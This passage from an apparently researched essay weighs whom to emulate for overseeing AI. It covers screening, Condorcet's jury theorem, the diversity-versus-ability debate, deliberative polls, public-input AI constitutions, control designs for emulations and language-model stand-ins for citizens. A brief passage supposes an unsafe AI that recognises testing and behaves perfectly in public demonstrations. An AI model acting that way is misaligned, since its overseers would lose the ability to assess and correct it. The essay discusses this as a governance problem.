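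An effect this small can't explain why so few philosophers are theists. If a project selected the top tenth of American adults on a test as weakly related to religiosity as the one in the last study, the share of believers would fall from 78% to about 71%, assuming religiosity follows a bell curve. Among the philosophers, it was 19%. These puzzles measure only a small part of what makes a good philosopher, so other skills might have a larger effect. But most of the gap probably comes from who enters the profession and who stays in it. A project that tested candidates for the skills it needed, instead of recruiting professional philosophers, might therefore get a much more representative group.

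It is hard to separate the effects of studying philosophy from differences in who chooses to study it. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) report that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already did far better than the general population on similar puzzles. They also examined the records of more than half a million American undergraduates. After adjusting final-year results for students' scores on arrival, they found that philosophy students still scored higher than every other major on verbal and logical reasoning. So philosophy attracts good reasoners and also seems to make them reason better.

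Prinzing and Vazquez did not examine religious belief, but researchers could use the same method to study it. They could ask students about their beliefs at the start and end of their degrees, and see whether philosophy students lost their faith more often than chemistry students who started out equally religious.

Philosophers of religion have presumably studied the arguments about God more closely than anyone. De Cruz cites a 2009 survey in which 72% of them were theists, compared with 12% of other philosophers. But believers are more likely to choose the subject, so this doesn't show that the arguments for God are good. In her own survey, 44% of respondents mentioned their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for specialising in it. Respondents' changes of mind nearly balanced out, with 17 people moving from belief to non-belief and 13 moving the other way.

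On this evidence, philosophical skill probably causes some loss of faith, but not nearly enough to justify a panel that is two-thirds atheist. Even a larger effect wouldn't settle the matter, because philosophers might lose their faith either because they notice that religious claims are false or because their training teaches them to give too little weight to religious experience. In the second case, they would share the sort of blind spot that makes majority decisions dangerous. The fact that skilled people tend to agree doesn't show which explanation is right. A quota for believers, with places for each of the main religions, would protect a project against this blind spot and would probably reduce the panel's skill only slightly.

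### Screens most cultures would accept

Some screens favor particular values much more than others do. Almost every culture condemns murder and fraud. A secular Swede and an Indonesian imam may disagree about how people should live, but each would want to keep a swindler out of his own delegation. This suggests testing a screen's neutrality by asking whether people with very different values would accept it for candidates from their own side.

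Feygin and colleagues propose a rule against people convicted of violent crimes, which would mostly pass this test. Their preference for people with little attachment to tradition would not, because the imam would be agreeing to give lower scores to much of his own congregation. They also want candidates who take a positive view of themselves, humanity and the future. This could count against people who have survived a war, and it could exclude many AI safety researchers, whom they would most like to upload.

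Even screening for good character can favor some values over others, though the screeners may sincerely believe they are testing only for trustworthiness. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether someone has to believe in God to be moral and have good values. In Indonesia 99% thought so, and in India 85%, compared with 31% in the United States and 10% in Sweden. An Indonesian selection board might therefore reject most of the philosophers in the 2020 survey as untrustworthy, which a Swedish board would probably find absurd.

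Screens for violence and fraud can also go wrong, because a criminal record depends on the courts as well as on the person. A South African court convicted Nelson Mandela of sabotage in 1964, and a strict rule against violent offenders might have excluded him. A warlord in a country without working courts may have no record at all. Assessors would learn more by talking to people over whom the candidate once had power, such as employees, tenants and former pupils. Someone who treated them well may still behave badly with far more power, but how a candidate treated them is closer to what a project needs to know than whether the candidate values tradition.

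A screen can be widely accepted and still be unfair. Most societies excluded women from public office for centuries, and many people today would exclude atheists or gay people. So a project should also require good evidence that people who fail a test are more dangerous. The preference against tradition rests partly on life satisfaction, which falls well short of such evidence.

### Who should set the screen?

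The project's founders are a poor choice to set the screening criteria, because they could define trustworthiness as agreement with themselves. Psychologists know more about what a test measures, but that doesn't qualify them to decide which values should count against someone. It would be better for juries of ordinary people to choose the criteria and for psychologists to design and run the tests. The juries should decide before anyone knows which candidates would fail.

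The jurors could represent the public better than the panel itself, since they wouldn't have to agree to a fatal scan. A few dangerous jurors would hardly matter, because the jury would decide by majority. If 2% of people are dangerous, the chance that at least seven of twelve random jurors are dangerous is about one in a billion. A shared prejudice is a much bigger worry. To guard against it, the project could recruit several juries in very different parts of the world and adopt a criterion only if every jury approved it. This would stop an Indonesian jury from excluding atheists, or a Swedish one from excluding people who live by tradition. It wouldn't stop a prejudice that all the juries shared, so the project would still need evidence that each criterion predicted danger.

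Such different juries might agree only on a fairly weak screen. Suppose it rejects half of the dangerous people and passes 98% of everyone else, at the same rates in every group. A panel of 100 would then have about a 65% chance of including at least one dangerous member, compared with 36% under the stricter screen.

The project could make up for much of this by changing the panel's rules. If irreversible actions needed five members' approval, the chance that the panel included enough dangerous people to approve one by themselves would be about 0.4%, compared with 1% under the stricter screen with three approvals. This rule also doesn't require turning away more people from one group than another. It wouldn't prevent lies and leaks, so the project would still want the best neutral tests available. It would also work badly for a group of five, because every member would have a veto.

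## Do selected experts judge better than diverse groups of ordinary people?

With the right rules, a panel of a hundred could be about as safe as a small vetted group, but it might still make worse decisions. Suppose the emulations have to decide whether a new AI system would deceive its operators when nobody was watching. Each of five specialists would probably judge this better than a nurse or a bus driver. But in theory, a large group of people who each judge only slightly better than chance can be as reliable as a few experts.

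### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his *jury theorem* in 1785. It assumes that a group decides a yes-or-no question with one correct answer by majority vote, that each person has the same chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. If each person is right more than half the time, adding people makes the majority more reliable, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Adding people makes the majority less reliable if each person is right less than half the time.

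If five experts are each right 70% of the time, there is a 31% chance that exactly three are right, a 36% chance that four are, and a 17% chance that all five are, so the majority is right 84% of the time. A panel of 101 people who are each right only 55% of the time does equally well. On average about 56 of them are right and a majority needs only 51, so the panel usually gets the right answer even when slightly fewer people than average are right.

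| Chance that each member is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48% | 46% | 34% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 70% | 84% | Over 99.99% |

A small drop in its members' accuracy would eliminate the panel's advantage. If they are right 48% of the time instead of 55%, the majority is right only 34% of the time, so the project would do better to ask one member at random. If the experts' accuracy fell by the same seven points, from 70% to 63%, their majority would still be right 73% of the time.

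People can easily do worse than a coin toss on a technical question. For example, an unsafe AI system that can tell when people are testing it might behave perfectly in every public demonstration. Most people who had seen only the demonstrations would then think it was safe, and a bigger panel of them would be more likely to reach that wrong conclusion.

Copying emulations doesn't help much either. If a project ran 101 copies of one person who was right 55% of the time, and the copies all thought alike, the majority would still be right 55% of the time. Running twenty copies of each of the five experts would leave the group's accuracy at 84%. Under the theorem, adding voters improves accuracy when their errors are independent, and copies of the same mind will tend to make the same errors.

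Different people also make the same errors if they rely on the same misleading evidence. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each panel member has a 25% chance of answering those questions correctly and a 62.5% chance on the rest. The members are still right 55% of the time on average. But the panel of 101 now gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, and a panel of a million would do no better.

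Misleading questions also make the experts' majority less accurate. If each expert also has a 25% chance of answering those questions correctly, and does well enough on the rest to average 70%, their majority is right 78% of the time.

Dietrich (2008) argues that no single way of interpreting the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, likewise describe a basic tension between voters' independence and their competence. People's errors on a particular question may well be independent, but you can't be sure that the question isn't misleading. It is plausible that people are usually right when you average over many questions, but then their errors are no longer independent, because the same questions mislead nearly everyone.

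The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. There may be none if the emulations are voting on whether a person may make unlimited copies of herself. The same arithmetic then gives how often a panel's vote will match the public's majority view. If 55% of the public want to limit copying, a random panel of 101 will vote for a limit 84% of the time, and a random group of five will do so 59% of the time. If only 48% of AI researchers want a limit, a panel of 101 randomly chosen researchers will vote for it 34% of the time. On questions like this, the advantage of a large representative panel is that it reflects what the public wants, whether or not that is wise.

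### Can diversity beat ability?

Condorcet's voters choose between two answers supplied to them. Emulations in charge of AI would also have to think of answers, for example by designing a way to monitor a system much faster than they are. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) argue that a random group can be better at thinking of answers than a group of the best individuals.

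Their main evidence is a computer simulation. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each one a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver had three jump lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the jumps 1, 4 and 11 would first check the next point and move there if its value was higher. It would then try a jump of 4, then 11, and repeat the cycle until none of its jumps led to a higher value. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no solver could find a higher value.

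Hong and Page ranked all possible solvers by how well they did alone, then compared the ten best with ten picked at random. In a typical run, the best solvers averaged 87.1 on their own and the random ones 85.6. But when each group worked together, the best ten averaged 92.56 and the random ten 94.53 over 50 trials. The best solvers tended to use the same jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

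Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain this result. It assumes that:

- no solver ever makes an answer worse
- no solver always finds the best answer
- for every answer except the best one, at least one solver can improve on it
- one type of solver is better than all the others

The theorem then guarantees that, for some group sizes, a random group will beat a group of the best.

In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2013) relies heavily on this work to argue that an assembly chosen by lottery would make better decisions than one made up of supposedly smarter people, because it would contain more ways of seeing a problem.

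In her example, three members of the French parliament are choosing a city for a pilot programme. The first proposes Marseille, which would score 7 out of 10. The second points out that Paris would score 8. The third objects that Paris is expensive and suggests Grenoble, which would score 9. Grenoble reminds the first member of Caen, a less polluted city of similar size, which would score 10. He already knew about Caen but would probably not have thought of it without the others.

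Landemore says that this argument is purely theoretical and describes an ideal kind of deliberation. The argument assumes that people recognise a better answer as soon as somebody names it, as the three politicians do with cities, and this is especially doubtful for a world panel. If one politician cared mainly about cost and another about pollution, they might never agree to move on from Grenoble. Members of a world panel would disagree about much more. Five experts with similar values would have fewer ideas but would agree more easily on which was best.

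### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two answers can be equally good. Solvers can then move from one to the other without improving anything, and the whole group can get stuck below the best answer. The theorem holds if no two answers are equally good.

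To show why the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson imagines six types of solver, one for each face of a die, with type 1 the best. Fifty rolls of the die produce a random group, which will almost certainly contain all six types. Another 10,000 rolls produce a larger pool, and the best fifty solvers in it will almost certainly all be type 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, fifty copies of a solver do no better than one, and all six types together always find the best answer while type 1 alone does not. The random group therefore wins, because it contains the best solver and the five other types.

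Thompson adds that an employer could apply the theorem only by making large numbers of clones of each job applicant. This is absurd for a normal employer. An emulation project could do it, but still couldn't rely on the theorem, because its copies could divide up the work. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, asks whether you would rather have one Terence Tao, the mathematician, or a hundred of him working on a very hard problem. On Hong and Page's assumptions, the other ninety-nine would be useless. Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions that allow members to disagree and don't require clones. He offers it to show how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions, not as a description of society.

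Page replied in a comment that The College Fix printed at the end of *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*. He said that he and Hong had left out the condition about equal values because two random values have no chance of being equal, and that the other conditions were strong because the random group had to win every time. The simulation suggested that it would often win under weaker conditions. Page titled the comment "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may not)", which is easier to defend than the claim in his 2007 book, where he compared the certainty of the result to 1 + 1 = 2.

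Thompson also criticised the simulation. She reproduced the result but thought the random group won because randomness often improves algorithms. When she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random group.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, disagree with this part of her criticism. Hong and Page's measure compares the order of people's jumps as well as their lengths, so it poorly measures how many different jump lengths a group has. When they built groups that covered as many jump lengths as possible, these groups clearly beat the random ones, so variety does seem to explain the result. They also repeated the original comparison with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

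But they found a more serious problem with using the simulation as evidence against experts. Because the values around the ring are random, the "best" solvers are just the luckiest, and they are no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next ring. An expert's skill should carry over to new problems of the same kind.

Grim and colleagues therefore made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points tended to have similar values. Some solvers now did well across different rings, and once the rings were smooth enough, groups of the best solvers beat random groups by a small but consistent margin. Random groups won again when solvers could choose from a much wider range of jumps. Groups of the best solvers generally did better than random groups when the groups were small, and worse when they were large.

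Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) explain in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* why group size matters. In nearly half of the original simulation's runs, the ten random solvers together had all twelve possible jumps, so they could try every one. Five random solvers would have only about nine of the twelve on average. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept that the theorem's proof is valid and that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that these models can't reliably show when it does.

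The 2012 simulation study *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier findings that diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, and ability matters more when it solves hard technical or mathematical problems. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, concludes that diversity alone is not enough to show that democratic deliberation is better than every undemocratic alternative.

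Checking an AI system for hidden flaws is a technical problem, and people who are good at finding flaws in one system are probably good at finding them in the next, which favours experts. But the simulations give a project a reason not to pick all five of its experts from the same laboratory. The project may do better with someone slightly less accomplished who looks for flaws in a different way. Most ordinary people would have no useful method for this task, although they might know a great deal about how an AI system's mistakes would affect a hospital or a farm.

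### Are ethicists better at ethics?

Anyone who chose people for philosophical competence would be hoping that those people judge moral questions better than others do. If they do, irrelevant details should influence their judgments less.

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether wording affects people's choices. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another would give a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of people chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that option, only 22% chose it.

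Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and academics in other fields a version of this disease problem and variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing another person's death. Changing the wording of the disease problem and the order of the trolley cases influenced the philosophers' answers as much as the other academics'. Making the philosophers wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects.

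Knowing the subject did not reduce the framing effects either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found effects just as large among people who said they already knew about the trolley problem or this kind of framing effect, people who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, and people who claimed expertise on the issues in question.

This is a problem for any plan to let a few philosophers settle moral questions, because whoever writes their briefing could influence the answer. The same is true of ordinary people, so the result doesn't show that a lay panel would do better. Emulation would let operators check for this influence. They could tell one copy that 200 of 600 people would be saved and another that 400 of the 600 would die. If the copies disagreed, the wording might be responsible, and the operators could run more copies to check. They can't do this with a living philosopher, who would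 remember the first version.

The behaviour of a project's philosophers would also matter. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight moral matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, replying to students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they also measured behaviour directly instead of relying only on self-reports.

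The ethicists had stricter views on some issues but did not behave better overall. About 60% of them thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other subjects. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

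Schwitzgebel and Rust's *The Behavior of Ethicists* reports that, across their research, ethicists on average behave no differently from other professors. In one study that covered many kinds of behaviour, ethicists were no more or less likely than other professors to live up to their stated views.

Ethicists might still be right about meat, just as a doctor who smokes can give good advice about smoking. But a project that emulated ethicists would give them power as well as seek their advice, and these studies are no reason to expect the average ethicist to use that power better than the average chemist. The studies also measured fairly small duties, such as replying to students, and nobody knows how well these predict what someone would do with many copies of themselves. A project that wanted kind and honest people would have to test each candidate for those traits, because a doctorate in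 ethics is poor evidence of either.

### What deliberation does to ordinary people's opinions

Ordinary people might judge much better after they have had time to learn about a subject. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll* to find out what they would think then. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts with opposing views. The researchers then repeat the survey.

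In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues held America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. A control group answered the same questions as the participants without attending, so the researchers could check whether that month's news had changed people's opinions.

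The views of those who attended changed a lot, mostly towards the other party's. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive proposals they had liked. Participants also came to dislike the other party's supporters less, and the share who thought American democracy was working well rose from 30% to 60%.

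The control group makes this good evidence that deliberation changes opinions, but weaker evidence that deliberation improves them. A compromise between two parties can be worse than either party's policy. People may also soften their views because they have spent a pleasant weekend with their opponents, and might harden them again at home. The best evidence of improvement is that participants in deliberative polls usually know more about the subject afterwards.

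In an earlier series of polls, between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas asked samples of their customers to consider how the state should meet its future electricity needs. On average, the share of customers willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. An ordinary survey would have missed this change, and Texas went on to build more wind power than any other state. But there was no known correct amount of wind power to check the customers' judgment against, so even this success doesn't tell us how often lay panels are right.

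These polls are encouraging about how an emulated panel would do in its first few days. Ordinary people can follow complicated arguments, and many will change their minds. The polls can't show what would happen after a hundred years of continuous discussion. They also depend on organisers who recruit good experts from both sides and write fair briefings, so even a panel of ordinary people needs experts, and somebody has to choose them.

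### Asking the public how AI should behave

Two AI companies have compared their own choices about AI values with the public's. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a *constitution*, a written set of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, on a public version that became known as *Collective Constitutional AI*.

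About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, voted on possible rules for a chatbot and proposed their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that sorts people into groups by how they vote. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with wide support across the groups, and turned them into a constitution. They then trained one small model on it and another on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

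About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended more than Anthropic's version to describe behaviour to encourage rather than behaviour to avoid. The participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the researchers left that question out.

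The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, which included age, disability and religion. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI. It doesn't show that they generally judge better than experts. Experts chose the platform, edited the statements and did all the training, and a team told to write rules against bias might have matched the result.

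In 2025, OpenAI instead asked more than 1,000 people from many countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts and explain their choices. It then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave, and compared the two sets of rankings.

The two rankings mostly agreed. OpenAI changed the document to address some of the disagreements but not others. Some participants were more willing than OpenAI to let the models write sexual content for adults or tailor political messages to particular audiences. OpenAI said it needed more research before allowing the sexual content, and it rejected the tailored political messages because of the danger of mass political persuasion.

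OpenAI may well have been right about political messages. Few people who rank a single answer will think about the effects of a model writing a hundred million, but the company has to. OpenAI also had commercial interests in the outcome, though, and it decided which of the public's disagreements to accept. The participants were advisers, like the members of most citizens' assemblies. Anthropic has also kept the final say. Its staff wrote most of the much longer constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

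These comparisons suggest that developers and the public agree about much everyday behaviour, such as being honest and not helping people to hurt each other. A small group of well-meaning experts could probably handle those matters without upsetting many people. Developers and the public disagreed about liberty, sex and politics, which would matter far more if emulations were making laws. The first emulations might also make choices that nobody could reverse, whereas a company can correct a chatbot's rules in the next version.

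Neither company measured whose choices were better. A project could test this with living people before it scanned anyone. It could ask five vetted candidates and 101 people chosen by lottery the same questions about AI, such as whether a particular system will pass a particular safety test next year. Each group would study the evidence and vote, and the project would compare their answers with the results once they were known.

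If the experts' majority was right 84% of the time and the panel's only 34%, about a dozen unrelated questions would usually be enough to show the difference. If the panel's majority was right 78% of the time, the project would need nearly 700. On questions whose answers can never be checked against events, such as how many copies of a person should exist, the test could only measure how far the two groups disagreed.

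## Could vetted experts and a representative panel be combined?

Vetted experts would probably be better than a representative panel at spotting a deceptive AI, but the panel would better reflect what people want from the future. A project could therefore divide the work between them. The possible designs differ mainly in who makes the final decisions and who can stop the emulations.

### Who has the last word

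| Design | Who decides | What limits abuse | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery among people who pass a minimal screen | The emulated panel | The screen, and rules that require several members' approval | The panel drifts away from the public, and nobody outside can overrule it |
| Experts advise, a panel decides | The panel | Rival advisers and published advice | The panel sees only the options its advisers chose |
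| A few emulations do technical work while questions of value wait | The emulations, on technical questions only | A narrow job that outsiders enforce | Technical choices quietly settle questions of value |
| An elected or lottery-drawn body picks the templates and can end their mandate | The emulations, from day to day | The body's control of the hardware | The body can't tell when it should step in |
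| A living panel instructs a few emulations | The living panel | The panel's control of the hardware, and members who live under the results | The panel is too slow |

The lottery among screened people is the simplest mixture. It takes the choice away from the founders, and a weak screen with strict approval rules could make it fairly safe. But it combines the two groups' qualities in one set of people without giving anyone else power over them, so the public can't correct the panel if it goes wrong as a whole.

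South Korea tried the second design with living people in 2017, when the government asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members heard presentations, read study materials and then met for three days with experts and moderators. Of those who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after the presentations and reading, and 59.2% at the end. The panel recommended resuming construction, and the government did so.

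That question suited the method because it had two possible answers, each with supporters eager to point out the other side's mistakes. But a panel overseeing AI would often have to choose from a list written by its advisers. An adviser who wanted a particular plan could present it between an obviously reckless one and one that nobody could afford. The panel would therefore need the right to reject the whole list and hire other advisers. At least one of the emulated experts should also usually disagree with the rest.

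Limiting emulations to technical work might be safer, but the boundary is hard to draw because technical choices can involve value judgments. For example, the emulations might build a monitor that shuts down any AI system that seems dangerous. On its sensitive setting, it causes a hundred false alarms a year, some of them in hospitals, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a catastrophe. On the other setting, it causes one false alarm a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a catastrophe. Choosing between them means deciding how much harm to accept now for a safer future. The emulations could work out the consequences of each setting and leave the choice to the wider body. But if that body took twenty years to meet, the temporary settings would already have shaped a generation's lives.

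In the fourth design, a public body could choose the experts from vetted candidates, much as democracies appoint central bankers. The experts' power would then come from the public's choice, but the body would have to judge work it might not understand. To help with this, the body could ask a copy saved before a disputed decision to review what the running copies did later. This would expose a change in an expert's character, but not a fault the expert had from the start.

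### A panel of living people

A body that can choose and dismiss emulations without joining them could also instruct them. For example, five hundred living people, drawn by lottery, might set the goals for five vetted emulations and approve their most important decisions.

This would solve several problems of an emulated panel. Parents of small children and people whose religion forbids the scan could serve. The members would grow old under the rules they made. The project could replace a third of them every year, as Guerrero proposes for his lottery-drawn legislatures, without ending anyone's biological life. The emulations are the main group such a panel would represent badly, and they would need someone to speak for their interests.

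The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition argues that adding costly emulations to oversight bodies brings little legitimacy when living people with AI tools are available. This is convincing for the panel's seats. A farmer gains nothing from having her representative scanned, and may well trust the representative less afterwards. The memo also argues that emulations would probably be no more trustworthy than AI systems, since developers can inspect an AI's internal states more easily and will have put more effort into testing it. If that is right, the project might not need emulated experts either.

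The case for a living panel depends heavily on how fast the emulations run. At five times human speed, they would experience a week of the panel's deliberation as five weeks, which is a tolerable wait. At a thousand times human speed, the same week would last about 19 years for them, and their question might no longer matter by the time they got an answer.

Operators could pause the emulations while the panel met, but the emulations would then lose much of their speed advantage. The table shows how fast they would work overall if each consultation took seven days.

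| Emulations' own working time between consultations | Overall speed if they run at 5 times human speed | Overall speed if they run at 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 2 years | 4.8 times | 94 times |
| 20 years | 5 times | 510 times |

Emulations that consulted the panel after every 30 days of work would therefore gain little from running at a thousand times human speed instead of five times. At the higher speed, they would finish each 30 days of work in 43 minutes and then wait a week for the panel. To keep most of their speed, they would have to work for decades of their own time without supervision.

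According to the memo, early emulations will probably run at no more than about five times human speed, which is slow enough for a living panel to be practical. A panel would become much less practical if a rival ran faster emulations and consulted nobody. AI systems can already act too fast for people to check every step, and emulations at five times human speed couldn't check every step either. Living experts and slow emulations would both have to write rules in advance and rely on automatic monitors. Slow emulations would therefore have to offer something else, such as the chance to test copies of the same expert under different conditions.

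### The price of scanning more people

The memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing $1 to 2 billion, plus 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, chemicals and data storage. Schons gives much higher figures of roughly $100 billion for the first human wiring map and tens of billions for each later one. He scales up the expected cost of mapping a mouse brain and assumes current equipment prices, while the memo assumes that engineers can combine fast microscopes with a method of preparing tissue that now works only with slower ones. Both estimates are rough, and Schons says the true cost of a first human emulation could easily be ten times his guess.

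Running the emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to the H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. At the memo's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the middle estimate of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. But Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. A 2008 roadmap put the computing power required between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second.

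Running another copy of an emulated person takes as much computing as running a new person. Running a hundred emulations would cost about $35 billion a year, whether they were twenty copies each of five people or one copy each of a hundred. The only extra cost of emulating a hundred different people would therefore be 95 more scans.

The project could reuse most of its scanning equipment. If a set of microscopes lasts three to five years and scans one brain a year, the parts cost between $200 million and $700 million per brain. For 95 more people, that is $19 to 63 billion, about as much as running the hundred emulations for six months to two years. Labour and chemicals would add to this. But if each later scan cost $20 billion, which is consistent with Schons's estimate, the extra scans would cost $1.9 trillion. Scanning the extra people could therefore add moderately to the project's cost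 or make it unaffordable, depending on which estimate is closer.

Scanning people quickly would also be expensive. One set of microscopes would take 95 years to scan 95 people, so scanning them all in a year would take 95 sets, with parts costing $95 billion to $190 billion.

A shortage of chips is a weaker argument for a small group, because emulations can take turns. If the hardware can run only five emulations at once, operators could divide a hundred people into twenty groups of five and run each group for 72 minutes a day. At five times human speed, each person would experience six hours a day. The operators would have to swap saved minds in and out quickly, and mix the groups so that everyone could eventually talk to everyone else.

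Living people are still far cheaper. At $200 an hour, the memo's figure for a senior professional, 500 panel members would cost $100,000 an hour, as much as two and a half emulations.

### Language models as stand-ins

A language model that imitated each panel member could answer at any hour for a few cents. It might stand in for living people when emulations were working too fast for them, or represent someone who refused a scan. Researchers are exploring related ideas for ordinary politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses models that act as citizens' agents, as well as earlier work on participatory budgets and Swiss direct democracy. *Habermolt* (2026) is about delegating deliberation to AI representatives.

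Much of the interest goes back to a 2024 study of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the model predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

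*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, updated November 2026) compared several kinds of AI stand-in for real people. Those that knew only a person's demographics, such as age and sex, were right 60.4% of the time. Interviews raised this to 69.4%, and interviews plus surveys to 72.8%. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Personal information did not improve predictions of how people would behave in economic games with real money.

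Scores like these can be misleadingly high because many people give the same answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested both the people and their stand-ins in 19 new studies. On a scale where 100% means perfect agreement, the stand-ins scored 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for stand-ins given only demographic facts, 73.4% for a model given no information about the person, and 62.9% for random answers. The average correlation between people and their stand-ins was only 0.20. Since the stand-ins were built from hundreds of answers, a lack of information doesn't fully explain the weak match.

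The two studies' results differ partly because Park and colleagues predicted answers to an established survey, while Peng and colleagues used new studies, many with unfamiliar questions. A panel overseeing AI would mostly face unfamiliar questions, so Peng and colleagues' less favorable result is the better guide.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that an even simpler method, guessing the average human answer for everybody, was more accurate than asking the language model in all four datasets it examined. The paper also measured how well the model captured the reliable differences between one person's answers to particular questions and other people's, which are what make a stand-in worth having. The model captured about a tenth of these differences, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%. The model's share was roughly a quarter on ten questions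 about which policies people supported, and less than 1% on the other questions.

Training a model on human answers doesn't reliably fix this. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2% with a model trained partly on other participants' answers to the same questions. A project could do that only after asking many people the question, and it would then have little need for the stand-ins. Ahn and colleagues examined two specially trained models, and both captured less of what was particular to each person than the untrained versions did.

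The errors are also uneven across groups. Peng and colleagues found that stand-ins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious habits. Poor and devout people, whom the scan and the screening might already leave out, would get the least accurate stand-ins. The stand-ins were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less worried about online tracking, than the people they represented. A panel of them might therefore be too lenient toward the technology it was supposed to oversee.

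These errors would be hard to notice in conversation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one co-author's messages to build an AI that imitated the co-author. Friends and colleagues of the co-author chatted with two hidden participants and tried to pick out the real one. When the AI was paired with a friend pretending to be the co-author, they chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it was paired with the real co-author, they chose the co-author in only 13 of 20. Both results could easily be due to chance, and the AI imitated only one person. An AI that sounds right to someone's friends could still vote differently from that person.

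Jang and colleagues simulated the Shin-Kori debate with stand-ins, which they created by giving six language models the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 real survey respondents. Before any discussion, support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% in the real panel. After three rounds of debate, most of the stand-ins in all six models wanted to halt construction, whereas the real panel had chosen to resume it.

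The debate seemed to matter little, since stand-ins that never saw one another's arguments reached similar views. The simulation was much thinner than the real event, with only five biographical facts for each stand-in. Still, the result is a poor basis for letting simulated citizens decide when the real ones are unavailable.

Stand-ins agree with one another too easily for a project to rely on them whenever they agree and refer everything else to the living panel. In another of Jang's experiments, all 640 simulated Koreans chose the same answer to a question about family policy, while real Koreans split 61% to 39%.

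Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to find arguments. Over three rounds, the simulated debaters nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave. Staff could run such debates the night before a living panel meets and give its members a list of objections to consider, without counting any simulated votes.

### Mandates that run out

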